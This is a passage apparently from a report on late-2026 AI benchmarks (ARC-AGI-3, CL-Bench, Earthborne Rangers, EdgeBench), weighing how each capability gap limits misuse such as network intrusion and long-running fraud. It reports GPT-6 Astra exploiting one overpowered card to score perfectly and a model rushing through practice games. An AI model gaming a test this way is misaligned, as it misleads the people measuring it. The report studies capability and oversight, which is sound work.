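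Not every developer has caught up. Grok 4.7 scored about 10% on ARC-AGI-3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash about 6%, although DeepSeek's model scored 94.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2. So a model can be very good at inferring a rule from examples and still be poor at discovering one by acting. Some of the gap may come from the harness, which isn't specified in the *Results* table. The gap was still wide for some current models in the autumn of 2026, and whether it protects anyone depends partly on which model an attacker can use.

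Developers outside the top companies also made progress. ARC Prize runs a contest for systems that outsiders build specifically for the test. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tufa Labs won the 2026 round with 72.56%. The winning systems are open source and run offline.

### How the models of spring 2026 failed

Before scores rose sharply, ARC Prize reviewed 160 replays of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, each with a record of the model's reasoning at every move. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes how staff wrote out the right strategy for each game, had AI coding agents compare it with the models' reasoning, and checked the findings by hand.

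The most common failure was learning what a move did without working out how it helped reach the goal. In one game, the player has to turn a bucket to the correct side and dip it in paint to copy a target pattern. By its sixth move, Opus 4.7 knew that one key rotated the bucket and another dipped it, but it never combined the two into a plan, and it scored zero.

Models also mistook unfamiliar mechanics for those of Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban or Pong, and wasted moves testing rules from those games. GPT-5.5 took a game about combining keys for Breakout, the arcade game in which a ball knocks out bricks. It kept playing on that assumption, which was reasonable only as a first guess.

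The third failure is the most relevant to autonomy because it looks like success. Opus 4.7 won the first level of one game in 37 moves while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. The level was forgiving enough that the mistake didn't matter. The second level required pushing objects into matching shapes, but Opus kept clicking on targets to "fill" them and never recovered. An agent that did this in the real world would be most confident just before its theory failed.

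The two models failed in opposite ways. Opus 4.7 quickly settled on a theory, often a wrong one, and stuck to it. GPT-5.5 had more ideas and was more likely to mention the right one, but it didn't commit to any of them. In a game built on mirror images, it named the mirror effect, then went on to consider Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi. ARC Prize called Opus 4.7's failure "wrong compression" and said GPT-5.5 failed to compress its observations into a theory at all.

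### One model, two harnesses

The harness may have caused part of the failure to commit. GPT-5.6 Sol had finished Pokémon FireRed and solved open problems in mathematics, so OpenAI looked for an explanation when the model scored 7.8%. It found that ARC Prize's harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. GPT-5.6 could see its past moves and some short notes, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

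OpenAI turned on two settings that it already used in its own products, one to keep the model's reasoning and one to compact the history. GPT-5.6's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much output. The new score is not directly comparable with Opus 5's 30.2%, which the press reported alongside it, because Opus 5 was tested on the harder private games.

Chollet accepted most of this. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out harnesses that were built for the benchmark or that contain knowledge of its format. He allows general-purpose settings that a company offers to all its customers and did not develop for the test. Companies will use different settings, which makes comparison harder, but he considers this acceptable if they report the settings and the cost.

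ARC Prize now publishes two kinds of score, defined in its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*. The Standard harness is the same for all models and lets each one carry forward the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's reasoning between moves and compacts long histories. GPT-6 Astra was the first big test of the difference. Its best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

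Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that the widely shared comparison of 99.9% for Astra against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 mixes the two harnesses. The fair comparison, with both models in the Standard harness, is 62.7% against 7.8%, still an eightfold improvement in two months. Constantin also notes that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than in the Standard harness at maximum effort, so keeping its thoughts helped Astra more than extra time to think.

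Astra's best run with the adapter also cost less, at $18,817 compared with $26,098 for its best run in the Standard harness. On games it solved in both setups, Astra used 49% fewer tokens and finished about 3.7 times faster with the adapter.

Those costs cover all 55 games in the semi-private set, which the foundation uses to test commercial models, so Astra's best run cost about $342 a game. The human testers cost ARC Prize about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses, or roughly a twenty-seventh as much. Many of those attempts failed, so the real difference is smaller. Either way, $342 would do little to prevent a harm that is worth thousands of dollars to somebody.

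In the adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The designers had expected people to remain more action-efficient than AI even after models could finish the games, because they assumed that a model would have to explore much more. They now report that once a leading model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. So on this narrow kind of problem, models gained sample efficiency and novel reasoning at about the same time.

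### What the scaffolding stood in for

The adapter contains no information about the games. It stops the software from discarding conclusions the model has already reached, so it makes up for a lack of memory, but the model still does the reasoning. GPT-5.6 had the same kind of help in July and scored only 38.3% on easier games, so the earlier models lacked more than memory.

A harness can do more than give a model memory. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one that makes a model write the rules of each game as a program, test the program against everything that has happened so far, and plan its moves by running it. The harness reached about 99% on the public games with Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and about 95% with GPT-5.6, without any change to the models' weights. The same models had scored between 1.5% and about 20%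 on the private games in the official tests.

Anyone can study the public games, though, and a method that suits them may fail elsewhere. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper reports that a harness built by a team at Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but that the model scored 0% on another game with or without it. When an engineer tunes a harness to one problem, the score partly reflects the engineer's intelligence as well as the model's. Chollet was objecting to this kind of help when he argued in March that a general intelligence should need no handholding, since ordinary people manage without it.

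That objection is weaker now, because Astra does some of the engineer's work itself. When ARC Prize let it run code, in a third harness called PRO-LONG, it built its own tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it wrote one program to find routes, one for combat, one for moving patrols, and one to check its predictions against what happened on the screen. Even without tools, it kept notes in what amounted to a private shorthand for the position of each object and the order of its next moves. The designers had predicted something like this in April, when they expected the best ideas in harnesses to end up inside the models, as step-by-step reasoning already had.

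As of late 2026, the gap in novel reasoning therefore makes little difference to harms that require an AI to understand an unfamiliar system with fixed rules, at least for anyone using one of the top models. The substitute is cheap, companies sell it as a standard setting, and the underlying ability has improved too. In the spring, ARC Prize warned that agents would have the same difficulties with unfamiliar websites, internal company tools and dashboards. If GPT-5.5's failures were good evidence of how agents would handle these, Astra's success should count as evidence too.

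Unlike these games, a company's network has people defending it. ARC Prize stresses that the games are deterministic and closed-ended. The same move in the same position always has the same result, each level has a definite goal, and no one changes the rules when the player starts to win. The player can also restart a level after a mistake, whereas an intruder who sets off an alarm usually can't start over. ARC-AGI-3 therefore provides almost no evidence about opponents who learn from each failed attempt, the case in which poor sample efficiency seemed hardest to make up for.

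The test also has little to do with lasting learning. ARC Prize describes carrying a lesson from one level to the next as continual learning, but the lesson is lost when the game ends. CL-Bench and Earthborne Rangers test improvement across repeated attempts.

Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the result impressive and saw it as vindication of his long-standing argument that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world, since Astra's notes look like one. He thinks the main unknown is how robust the ability is, and he expects plenty of failures on open-ended tasks. He also complains that OpenAI has disclosed little about how the system works, so it's unclear whether OpenAI trained Astra on similar games. The foundation tries to discount such training but can't fully detect it. Such training would make the score a poorer guide to general ability, but it would matter less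 for danger because a developer could give a model similar practice on other systems.

Neither ARC Prize nor Chollet treats the score as proof of general intelligence. At the launch, Chollet said that either AGI is possible and will eventually solve ARC-AGI-3, because ordinary people can, or AI is an automation tool that will always need human help with each new task. Astra's result counts against the second view, because Astra solved the games without help specific to them. But the first view implies only that an AGI would pass the test, and a lesser system might pass it too. ARC Prize made the same point in September, when it called Astra's result a step-function change in ability but declined to call it AGI.

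It also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness, which the models still cannot fully do. Faisal reports that in December Claude Fable 5.2 led in that harness with 81.2%, while GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% there and 100% in the adapter. A warning threshold of 80% would have flagged GPT-6.2 in the adapter but not in the Standard harness, which is a problem for schemes like OpenAI's proposal to track AI by a single number. The higher score is the better guide to danger, because someone who wanted to misuse a model would not choose settings that make it forget.

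The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027. It will test what the organizers call the invention gap, the difference between applying known ideas and coming up with new ones. This gap would probably slow an AI trying to do original research. It would do less to prevent break-ins and fraud, since most of those reuse existing methods.

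## CL-Bench and Earthborne Rangers, two tests of improving with practice

Little of what a player learns in one ARC-AGI-3 game carries over to the next, because each game has its own rules. In most jobs, though, tomorrow's tasks resemble today's, so a worker who remembers today's will do better. Two benchmarks from the summer of 2026 test whether AI systems improve with this kind of practice. *Continual Learning Bench* (CL-Bench), from researchers at UC Berkeley, the University of Wisconsin–Madison and the company Snorkel AI, gives a system a series of related problems. *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has a system play one board game repeatedly.

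At first, both groups found that models learned little from practice. Epoch has kept testing newer models, and by October some were learning noticeably more.

### How CL-Bench hides something to learn

A test of learning has to keep raw ability out of the result. If a clever model could solve the problems without any experience of them, a cleverer model would look like a better learner. CL-Bench's designers therefore built each task around facts or patterns that no model could know in advance but that recur from problem to problem. Two or three specialists in each field then checked that the work was realistic and that experience would help. There are six tasks, with 301 problems in all:

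- answering 40 questions about an unfamiliar database
- fixing 19 bugs in two open-source programs
- working out which radio channels are in use from 90 scans, although some transmitters are silent for long stretches
- writing 20 reports on survival rates for a fictional disease, from five studies that each have a biased sample of patients
- playing 120 hands of poker against opponents with fixed habits
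- making 12 sales forecasts for a furniture company's three stores, with one store's records visible at a time

In the database task, the agent answers questions about Amazon product reviews. The designers gave the columns cryptic names, such as "vrf" for whether a purchase was verified, and stored prices in cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. The agent can run up to 15 exploratory queries per question. A correct answer scores 1 minus the fraction of those queries used, so a correct answer after three queries scores 0.8, and a wrong answer scores 0. An agent that remembers where verified purchases are recorded can count them with one query, while an agent starting fresh needs two or three.

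After question 20 the designers change the database, as a company might when it moves to a new system. Electronics get a new column of updated prices, but the old column stays, so a query that used to work still runs but returns an outdated price with no error message. The designers also rename a table and blank out 30% of the dates in another. The agent has to notice these changes itself and stop trusting some of what it learned.

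### Measuring what experience adds

To calculate a system's gain, the designers run it twice on every problem, once with its experience from the earlier problems and once starting fresh:

gain = score with experience − score without experience

A problem that is hard for a system is hard in both runs, so difficulty mostly cancels out. The six tasks use different scales, such as poker winnings and forecasting accuracy. To combine them, the designers divide the gain by the headroom, which is the distance between the system's score without experience and the maximum:

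normalized gain = (*W* − *F*) / (*M* − *F*)

Here *W* is the average score with experience, *F* is the average when starting fresh, and *M* is the maximum. If *F* is 0.40, *W* is 0.55, and *M* is 1.0, the system has gained 0.15 of a possible 0.60, or 25% of the headroom.

Claude Code, running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, also averaged about 0.55 on the database questions. But it averaged only 0.205 without experience, so it captured about 44% of the headroom. Comparing only the final scores would miss that Claude Code learned much more than the other system.

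Gain can also make a system that starts badly look better than it is. On the survival task, Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad had the largest gain of the 12 systems tested and the worst final score. Even after improving, it did worse overall than a forecaster who gave every group of patients the study's average.

The percentages probably understate how much the systems learned, because some of the maximum scores are unreachable. A perfect score on the database task, for example, requires answering every question without running a query. No human scores exist yet for comparison, though Snorkel AI is helping to produce some. Without them, nobody can say whether a quarter of the headroom is poor by the standard of a competent new employee.

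### What the models of spring 2026 learned

The simplest system, Sonnet 4.6 with its entire history left in its working text, did best, capturing 25.4% of the headroom according to *Continual Learning Bench*. The project's public leaderboard gives slightly different figures, and the table shows both for nine of the 12 systems. Figures in the text come from the paper unless otherwise noted.

| How the system remembers | Model | Gain in the paper | Gain on the leaderboard | Cost of all six tasks |
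|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its full history | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | 24.1% | $30 |
| Claude Code, with compaction | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | 24.1% | $39 |
| Mem0, a memory store | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | 22.4% | $18 |
| Keeps its full history | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 18.9% | $18 |
| Keeps its full history | Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.5% | 19.5% | $50 |
| Writes its own notes | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | 18.2% | $32 |
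| Codex, with compaction | GPT-5.4 | 14.6% | 12.0% | $27 |
| ACE, a playbook | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | 7.7% | $63 |
| Writes its own notes | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | 15.6% | $14 |

In CL-Bench, no memory system reliably improved on keeping the full history in context. The paper makes the stronger claim that plain in-context learning beats systems built to manage memory. That holds for ACE, which updates a playbook of lessons after each problem, and for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 when they kept their own notes. But Gemini 3.1 Pro learned somewhat more with notes than with its full history. Mem0, which extracts facts at each step and later retrieves the ten most relevant, tied with the full history in the paper and beat it on the leaderboard when both used the same model. Claude Code nearly tied with the full history overall and did much better on the database questions, where the full history captured only about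 25% of the headroom.

Keeping the full history in context works only while it fits. CL-Bench acknowledges that real deployments may last much longer than its longest task, which has 120 problems. An agent running a fraud for six months would fill any current context window and have to rely on notes, retrieval or compaction, and how well those worked varied widely between systems.

Generally stronger models did not reliably learn better. Google's small, fast Gemini 3 Flash captured 16.4% of the headroom with its full history, compared with 6.2% for the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro. Sonnet 4.6 also scored above Opus 4.7, a newer and more expensive model from the same company, though their margins of error overlap.

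Systems learned best when they had a fact to remember. On the radio task, GPT-5.4 raised its average from 0.22 to 0.51 because it could reuse channels found in earlier scans, which still exist when their transmitters go quiet. The systems learned almost nothing on the survival task, which required combining evidence from conflicting studies, although experts had confirmed that the data contained a pattern.

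Much of the information an intruder needs inside a company's network is the kind that is easier to learn, such as which server holds the payroll and which account can open it. An intruder who makes fewer exploratory queries also leaves fewer traces for a security team to notice. AI's learning gap in early 2026 was therefore smallest in a skill that matters for break-ins.

### How the learning went wrong

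According to *Continual Learning Bench*, a common failure was forming a wrong belief early and keeping it, even after feedback that answers based on it were wrong.

Some agents made the opposite mistake. In the furniture task, one agent scored 0.945 on a forecast, decided it had overestimated sales of a king-size bed frame in New York, and predicted flat sales of about 228 a year. Its next score was 0.936. It then decided its estimate had been too low and forecast growth of about 16% a year, reaching 580 by 2040. The score had barely changed, but the agent gave it more weight than everything it knew about long-run demand in New York.

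A third agent had the right notes but didn't use them. By the fifteenth report on the fictional disease, it had already seen in earlier studies the variables that defined the patient groups. The new study left out some of those variables, and the agent decided that 28 of the 36 groups came from "a different study schema". It gave all 28 the same three survival figures and scored close to zero.

Keeping notes could make a system much worse at poker. With no memory of earlier hands, Sonnet 4.6 won 317 big blinds over the 120 hands (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets, and the usual unit for measuring winnings). With a notepad, it won 115. Five of the 12 systems did worse with experience than without it. Their opponents were simple programs with fixed rules, including one that called every bet. A player who knew those rules would win about 9.5 big blinds a hand, but the best system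 averaged less than three.

The poker opponents never adjusted to the player, although the designers swapped one for another every few dozen hands. Fraud investigators and security teams do adjust, and a system that can't exploit an opponent that never folds would probably struggle more against someone trying to mislead it. The poker results are CL-Bench's best evidence that the gap in continual learning protected people in early 2026, though only against harms that depend on outplaying a particular opponent over time.

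The designers also measured how much a system kept when conditions changed. They compared its gain on the first problem after a change, when it could rely only on earlier experience, with its gain on the problems that followed. GPT-5.4 with its full history and ACE both kept almost nothing useful across a change, and gained mostly from repeated exposure to the same conditions. Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad kept the most but was slower to pick up new information. These results suggest that changing the surroundings often is a simple defense against systems like these. Security teams already do this when they rotate passwords and replace keys.

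CL-Bench's results cover models released between December 2025 and April 2026. In late November, the *Continual Learning Bench* leaderboard still listed the same 12 systems, with no score for Claude Fable 5 or any newer model. The designers tested only systems that store what they learn outside the model's weights. The gap in continual learning also makes coding agents less efficient. They re-read the whole codebase every time they start a fresh session, according to the highlights of Snorkel AI's *Benchtalks #3* (2026), an interview with project lead Parth Asawa.

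### An obscure board game

Earthborne Rangers is a card game in which a player explores a wilderness, gets past creatures and obstacles, and completes objectives. Epoch chose it because few people play it, so models are unlikely to have memorized good strategies. It is also almost all text, so models' poor vision won't limit them much. The test covers the first five days of the game's campaign, which take an experienced person two to four hours, and has 21 objectives. Mastering the game can take a person dozens of playthroughs.

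Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on Earthborne Rangers. The models received the rulebook, the map and a way to look up any card. Epoch told them that only their last playthroughs would count and encouraged them to take notes and learn from their mistakes. Their scores stayed roughly flat across 30 playthroughs, far below the score of an experienced human player, who had achieved 20 of the 21 objectives.

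Epoch expected the models to beat many human beginners, who it guessed would achieve between 0 and 8 objectives on a first attempt, usually toward the lower end. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 also outscored models from a year earlier, but their lead was already present in the first playthrough. Epoch found no sign that the ability to improve during the test had changed in that year.

### Why practice didn't help in July

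The main tactical problem was fatigue. In most games, damage lowers a health score. In Earthborne Rangers, it removes cards from the top of the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck is empty. The cards left in the deck are therefore the player's health, remaining time and resources all at once. Epoch's figures fit a simple rule, in which each round uses up one card plus the fatigue *f* the player takes, from a deck of 24:

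rounds per day = 24 / (1 + *f*)

An expert takes about 0.6 fatigue per round and gets about 15 rounds a day. Someone making random moves takes 3.5 and gets about 5.3. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 both took 2.1 and got about 7.7 rounds, roughly half as many as the expert. They pursued objectives without first dealing with the creatures that were wearing them down, and they kept doing this in later playthroughs.

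The other problem was that the models tried too few decks. Players build a deck before each playthrough, and the strongest deck may allow twice the score of the weakest. Epoch counts 32 broad types, from four backgrounds, four specialties and two roles. With 80% of playthroughs set aside for practice, a sensible player would try many types. But each model used its most common type for at least half of its practice games, and one never tried another. Newer models weren't better at this. GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.1 tried four to five times as many decks as Opus 4.8. In one long run, Gemini 3.1 Pro ended its last four practice games as fast as it could to get to the scored ones.

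Better memory would not have fixed this, because an agent can't record how well a deck works if it never plays it. A system in CL-Bench learns mainly from whatever comes next, while in Earthborne Rangers it has to choose to play worse for a while to find a better approach.

Epoch also tested whether notes written by someone else would help. It gave the models a guide with all the tactical and strategic advice an experienced player could think of, and they achieved 2 to 3.5 more objectives. Epoch called this gain modest, since the guide was close to an answer key. It later wrote a more specific guide, with a recommended deck and step-by-step instructions, which helped more.

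So part of the weakness in July came from the first guide, and the models could follow good advice better than they could produce it. This matters for misuse because a criminal who knows a trade can write the guide. The models' inability to learn from practice offers the least protection when a skilled person is willing to learn the task and pass on what they learned.

### Thirteen people, a new model and one card

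In July and August, Epoch AI tested people under conditions close to the models'. It recruited 15 participants from the personal and professional networks of the benchmark's creators, and two dropped out early. The other 13 varied in experience, and some already knew the game. Epoch paid them $30 an hour for up to 60 hours, with a 25% bonus for achieving 10 objectives and 50% for 15. They had up to ten playthroughs, and only the last two counted. The "median human" score on this benchmark is therefore the median for 13 motivated acquaintances of its creators, and these players are probably better at such games than most people. The best human score so far is a perfect 21.

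Then OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. Epoch now reports that frontier models score above the median human on average and occasionally match the best one. But Epoch modified the game that same month. Astra had reached a perfect score on more than half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, according to the Epoch AI staff page of Benjamin Ou, one of the benchmark's authors. The card let a player skip much of the fatigue management and careful travel that the test is meant to measure. The best human participant had used the same trick. Earlier models had also played the card, but none had identified how powerful it was.

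Epoch banned the card because it wanted to measure broad learning rather than whether a model can find "one weird trick". It reran GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and Astra without the card and published the scores from those runs. Older models keep their original scores. Epoch checked several models other than Astra and found that the ban made no significant difference to them, so the comparison with older models is probably fair.

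Banning the card makes the benchmark a better measure of learning, but scores with the card allowed are more relevant to danger. A system that reads the rules of an unfamiliar setting and finds the one move that makes the rest unnecessary could be dangerous without learning much else. Epoch still runs new models with the card allowed, though the leaderboard shows only scores from runs without it. A perfect score doesn't show whether Astra found the trick through practice or when it first read the cards.

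### Better at starting, or better at learning

A high final score can come from skill the model already had or from what it learned along the way. To tell these apart, Epoch AI compares two kinds of run. In the full run, a model has eight practice playthroughs and then two that count. In the short run, it has only the two that count, and Epoch tells it to score as high as it can immediately. The result of each run is the better of its two counted playthroughs. Epoch calls the difference between the two results the "ablated" learning score because the short run removes the practice. If a model achieves 6 objectives in the short run and 9 in the full one, its learning score is 3.

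The learning score uses the same idea as CL-Bench's gain but has a more generous baseline, because a model in the short run can take notes on its first playthrough and use them on its second. The score therefore leaves out whatever the model learns right away.

When Generality Labs, an independent auditor, reviewed the benchmark at the end of July, the models' learning scores were either negative or within the margin of error of zero. By October, in one experimental setting, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved 5 more objectives with ten playthroughs than with two. Other frontier models gained between 2 and 3. Epoch attributes the change to better notes, because it saw more capable models write more useful ones.

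Models quickly got better at playing this game and at least one other over the same months. *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* (Chen, 2026) reported in October that models had gone from barely beating that computer card game months earlier to winning over 90% of the time at its easiest setting and up to 20% at its hardest. Results like these show that each new model starts from a higher level, possibly because of training on similar games. The learning score compares a model only with itself, so a higher starting level can't raise it directly.

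Epoch also changed its prompts, the compaction threshold and the game itself between July and October, which makes the learning scores harder to interpret. GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher, nearly three objectives, when the software compacted its history at 250,000 tokens instead of near the limit of its context window. Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower at the smaller setting. Moving the threshold changed these models' scores about as much as eight extra playthroughs did for most frontier models in October.

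Models compact several times within a single playthrough, though, so a change in the threshold should affect both the full run and the short one, and most of its effect should cancel out in the learning score. The rise from about zero to between 2 and 5 objectives is probably real, but it comes from one board game and small samples.

The models' improvement also seems to level off. Epoch tried runs of 18 playthroughs and dropped them in September because the extra practice had little effect for its cost. People can need dozens of playthroughs to master the game, so some are presumably still improving long after the models have stopped.

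### What the auditor objected to

Epoch had paid Generality Labs for the audit. The auditors called the test "extremely well constructed" as a game benchmark, but thought it was weaker as a measure of continual learning because it failed to draw out what the models could do. They also found a bug in the game software, which Epoch fixed in August.

Most of the auditors' criticism concerned memory. A model could carry lessons forward only through its notes and the summaries it wrote during compaction. The agents managed their notes badly, leaving contradictions in place and filling them with anecdotes about particular games instead of long-term strategy. The auditors proposed regular sessions for reorganizing notes, warnings before each compaction, compaction at natural breaks in the game, and the same compaction method for every model.

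Epoch declined all of these. It argued that keeping notes in order and coping with compaction are abilities worth measuring. It found the case for a single compaction method compelling but kept each company's own because people use those in practice. But it accepted that the test probably doesn't measure the upper limit of what models can learn.

Epoch's choice is reasonable for forecasting how useful an ordinary product will be at work. For assessing danger, the best performance an agent can reach matters more. Someone building an agent for a months-long fraud could spend an afternoon adding the sessions for tidying notes, and its learning scores might then rise.

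Epoch has tried one such improvement itself. Since September, it has also run models in a scaffold where a lead agent can assign games to up to four helpers that play at the same time. Epoch had seen models repeat the same strategies and wondered whether helpers would explore more widely. The setup tests whether several copies of a model can substitute for one good learner. Epoch reports these runs in separate articles, and the leaderboard shows only single-agent results.

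The learning gap began to close about three months after July. It now seems to delay long-running harms rather than prevent them, mainly those that require weeks of adjustment to a particular target. It matters least where the lessons are facts an agent can write down, or where a skilled person can supply them.

Learning after release also weakens the tests that developers run before it. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, criticizes the practice of judging AI systems' safety at release as if the systems were fixed. In-context learning and memory features, which are already in wide use, change how a system behaves afterward. Epoch AI raised the same worry in July, when the models in its own test weren't learning: a system could pass a check for a dangerous ability and then acquire the ability through use. The October results show how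 much such a check might miss, since a tester who gave Opus 5.5 two playthroughs would have missed five of the objectives it could achieve after ten.

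## EdgeBench and how much experience AI needs to learn

By October 2026 some models were improving with practice, but they may still need far more of it than a person does. Poor sample efficiency could therefore hold AI back even after it can learn on the job. EdgeBench, a benchmark from the Chinese company ByteDance, measures how fast agents improve while they work on one task for 12 hours. ByteDance reported in July 2026 that this speed was doubling about every three months. However, this speed is not quite the same as sample efficiency, and some harms allow an attacker much more practice than others.

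### The case that efficiency matters more than memory

Ilya Sutskever, who heads Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (November 2025) that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared two students of competitive programming. One practices for 10,000 hours and memorizes every technique, while the other practices for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel agreed that the second student would have the better career. Sutskever thinks models are like the first student, only more so, because developers collect every contest problem they can find, generate variations and train on all of them. Such a model can win contests and still introduce a second bug when it fixes the first, then bring back the first when it fixes the second.

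Sutskever's other example is the teenager who can drive after ten hours of practice. Evolution might explain that, since our ancestors needed good sight and movement for hundreds of millions of years. But he doesn't think it explains how well people learn mathematics or programming, which are too recent to have influenced our evolution. He concludes that the brain has a better way of learning, and that machines could have one too. He says he has ideas about how but can't discuss them publicly. He has a commercial interest in the view that new methods now matter more than scale, because his company has raised far less money than its largest rivals.

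Part of the waste comes from reinforcement learning. In the simplest version, a model works through thousands of steps and learns nothing until it is graded at the end. A pass-or-fail grade carries at most one bit of information, the answer to a single yes-or-no question. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that on long tasks, models of the o1 generation learned less than one bit per 10,000 tokens they wrote. A chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong. Sutskever expects training to become more efficient when models can judge their progress during a task like this, but he regards poor generalization as the deeper problem.

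In *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, Yarrow Bouchard (2025) puts the chance of AGI before the end of 2032 at well under one in a thousand. Like Chollet, Bouchard equates general intelligence with the ability to learn quickly, so continual learning alone would not be enough. A bookkeeper with perfect memory would still be useless if she needed to see ten thousand duplicate invoices to notice that one supplier bills twice. Bouchard has cited AlphaStar, Google DeepMind's StarCraft II program, as an example of inefficient learning. It started from 971,000 human games and then played against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years.

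Bigger models may not fix this. Patel (2026), in *The sample efficiency black hole*, doubts that training has become much more sample-efficient in recent years, and thinks developers have mostly widened and improved the data. He estimates that a person takes in about 200 million tokens of language. Deaf people who sign and read take in far fewer, and they are just as intelligent. He also considers whether models need more data than people because they are smaller than brains, since a brain has about 100 trillion synapses and the leading models have roughly 5 trillion parameters (weights). Larger models do learn more from the same data. But in the equations that describe this, the errors from too few parameters and too little data add together, so extra parameters can't remove the error that comes from the data.

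These arguments are mostly about training, and a model that learned inefficiently in training can still learn quickly in use. GPT-6 Astra did so on ARC-AGI-3, where it needed fewer moves than the human baseline on most levels. Bouchard wrote ten months before that result, but odds of a thousand to one allow for very few surprises like it. Still, ARC-AGI-3's games are small and artificial, so they don't show whether models also learn quickly in realistic work.

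### Twelve hours on one task

*EdgeBench* (Zhu, Zhou, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 134 tasks, mostly drawn from real work in science, software, mathematics and office jobs, with some optimization puzzles and games. One task is to rewrite the programming tool Git in another language, and another is to predict when batteries will fail. On tasks with recorded times, human experts took 57 hours on average and up to 320. Agents get at least 12 hours. They can run their own tests as often as they like and submit work to a separate grader, which checks it against hidden cases and returns a score or a diagnosis.

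In one run, GPT-5.5 tried to reproduce the analysis behind the first detection of gravitational waves. Its first valid submission scored 42.8 out of 100, and it finished at 67.0. Only 27 of its 224 submissions raised its best score by at least 0.1 points. The biggest jump came in the fifth hour. The grader marked each part of the work separately, which had shown that the model's estimate of how the source moved was weak. The model made 17 submissions aimed at that part and raised its mark from 64 to 89.

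Single runs like this one are jagged, with long plateaus and sudden jumps. Zhu and colleagues ran each model three times on every task and averaged the results, and the averages rise smoothly:

| Model | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours | 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.0 | 45.7 | 49.8 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 36.8 | 42.1 | 46.3 | 48.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.7 | 34.0 | 38.0 | 39.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 26.0 | 30.4 | 34.9 | 37.4 |
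| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 23.3 | 27.1 | 29.9 | 31.0 |

### The log-sigmoid curve

The averages closely follow a curve with three adjustable numbers:

*S* = *C* / (1 + (*m* / *t*)^*b*)

Here *S* is the score after *t* hours, *C* is the ceiling the model is heading for, *m* is the time it takes to get halfway there, and *b* sets how steep the climb is. The curve is easier to read in another form:

*S* / (*C* − *S*) = (*t* / *m*)^*b*

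The left side compares the points the model has with the points it has yet to get. If *b* is 1, doubling the time doubles the ratio between them. A model with a ceiling of 60 that reaches 30 after one hour would have 40 after two hours, 48 after four and about 53 after eight, with each doubling adding fewer points than the one before.

Zhu and colleagues explain the shape by modeling a task as a network of small achievements, each of which makes related ones easier. Progress is slow at first because the agent has little to build on, and slow at the end because little remains to be achieved. If *x* is the share of the ceiling reached so far, the rate of progress is *b* × *x* × (1 − *x*), which is highest at the halfway point. Time is measured on a logarithmic scale because they assume that each step up in difficulty multiplies the amount of searching the agent has to do.

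The fit is less informative than it looks. It explains 99.8% of the variation on average, but each run's curve records the best score so far, so it can never fall, and an average of hundreds of such curves is bound to be smooth. Three other S-shaped curves fit almost as well, with typical errors of 0.40 points against 0.39. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the data can't distinguish between some of these curves and say they prefer theirs because of the explanation behind it.

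They also fitted the curve to the first 6.5 hours and predicted the rest to within a point. But after six hours the models were already within 2.0 to 4.5 points of their 12-hour scores, so there was little change left to predict.

The longest runs lasted 72 hours and covered 18 tasks and two models, so they can't show what an agent would learn in the six months Patel had in mind for his video editor. As the paper notes, the ceiling applies only to the period measured, because agents might find new approaches in a longer run. A longer run might also show agents falling behind people. According to METR (2026), agents' scores on most current tasks level off sooner than people's as spending rises. EdgeBench has no human learning curves, though Zhu and colleagues mention a long coding contest in which agents leveled off while strong human contestants kept improving.

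### What "learning speed" measures

To separate learning from prior knowledge, Zhu and colleagues picked 18 tasks on which the models all started out with similarly low scores, averaging roughly 7 out of 100. A model's learning speed is the average number of points it gains on these tasks in two hours. This speed rose about eightfold in the 221 days between GPT-5-Codex, released in September 2025, and GPT-5.5, which is one doubling every 74 days. A line through the two best models at each date gives a slower rate, about one doubling every three months. ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026), the research team's own summary, says the speed "approaches" that slower rate.

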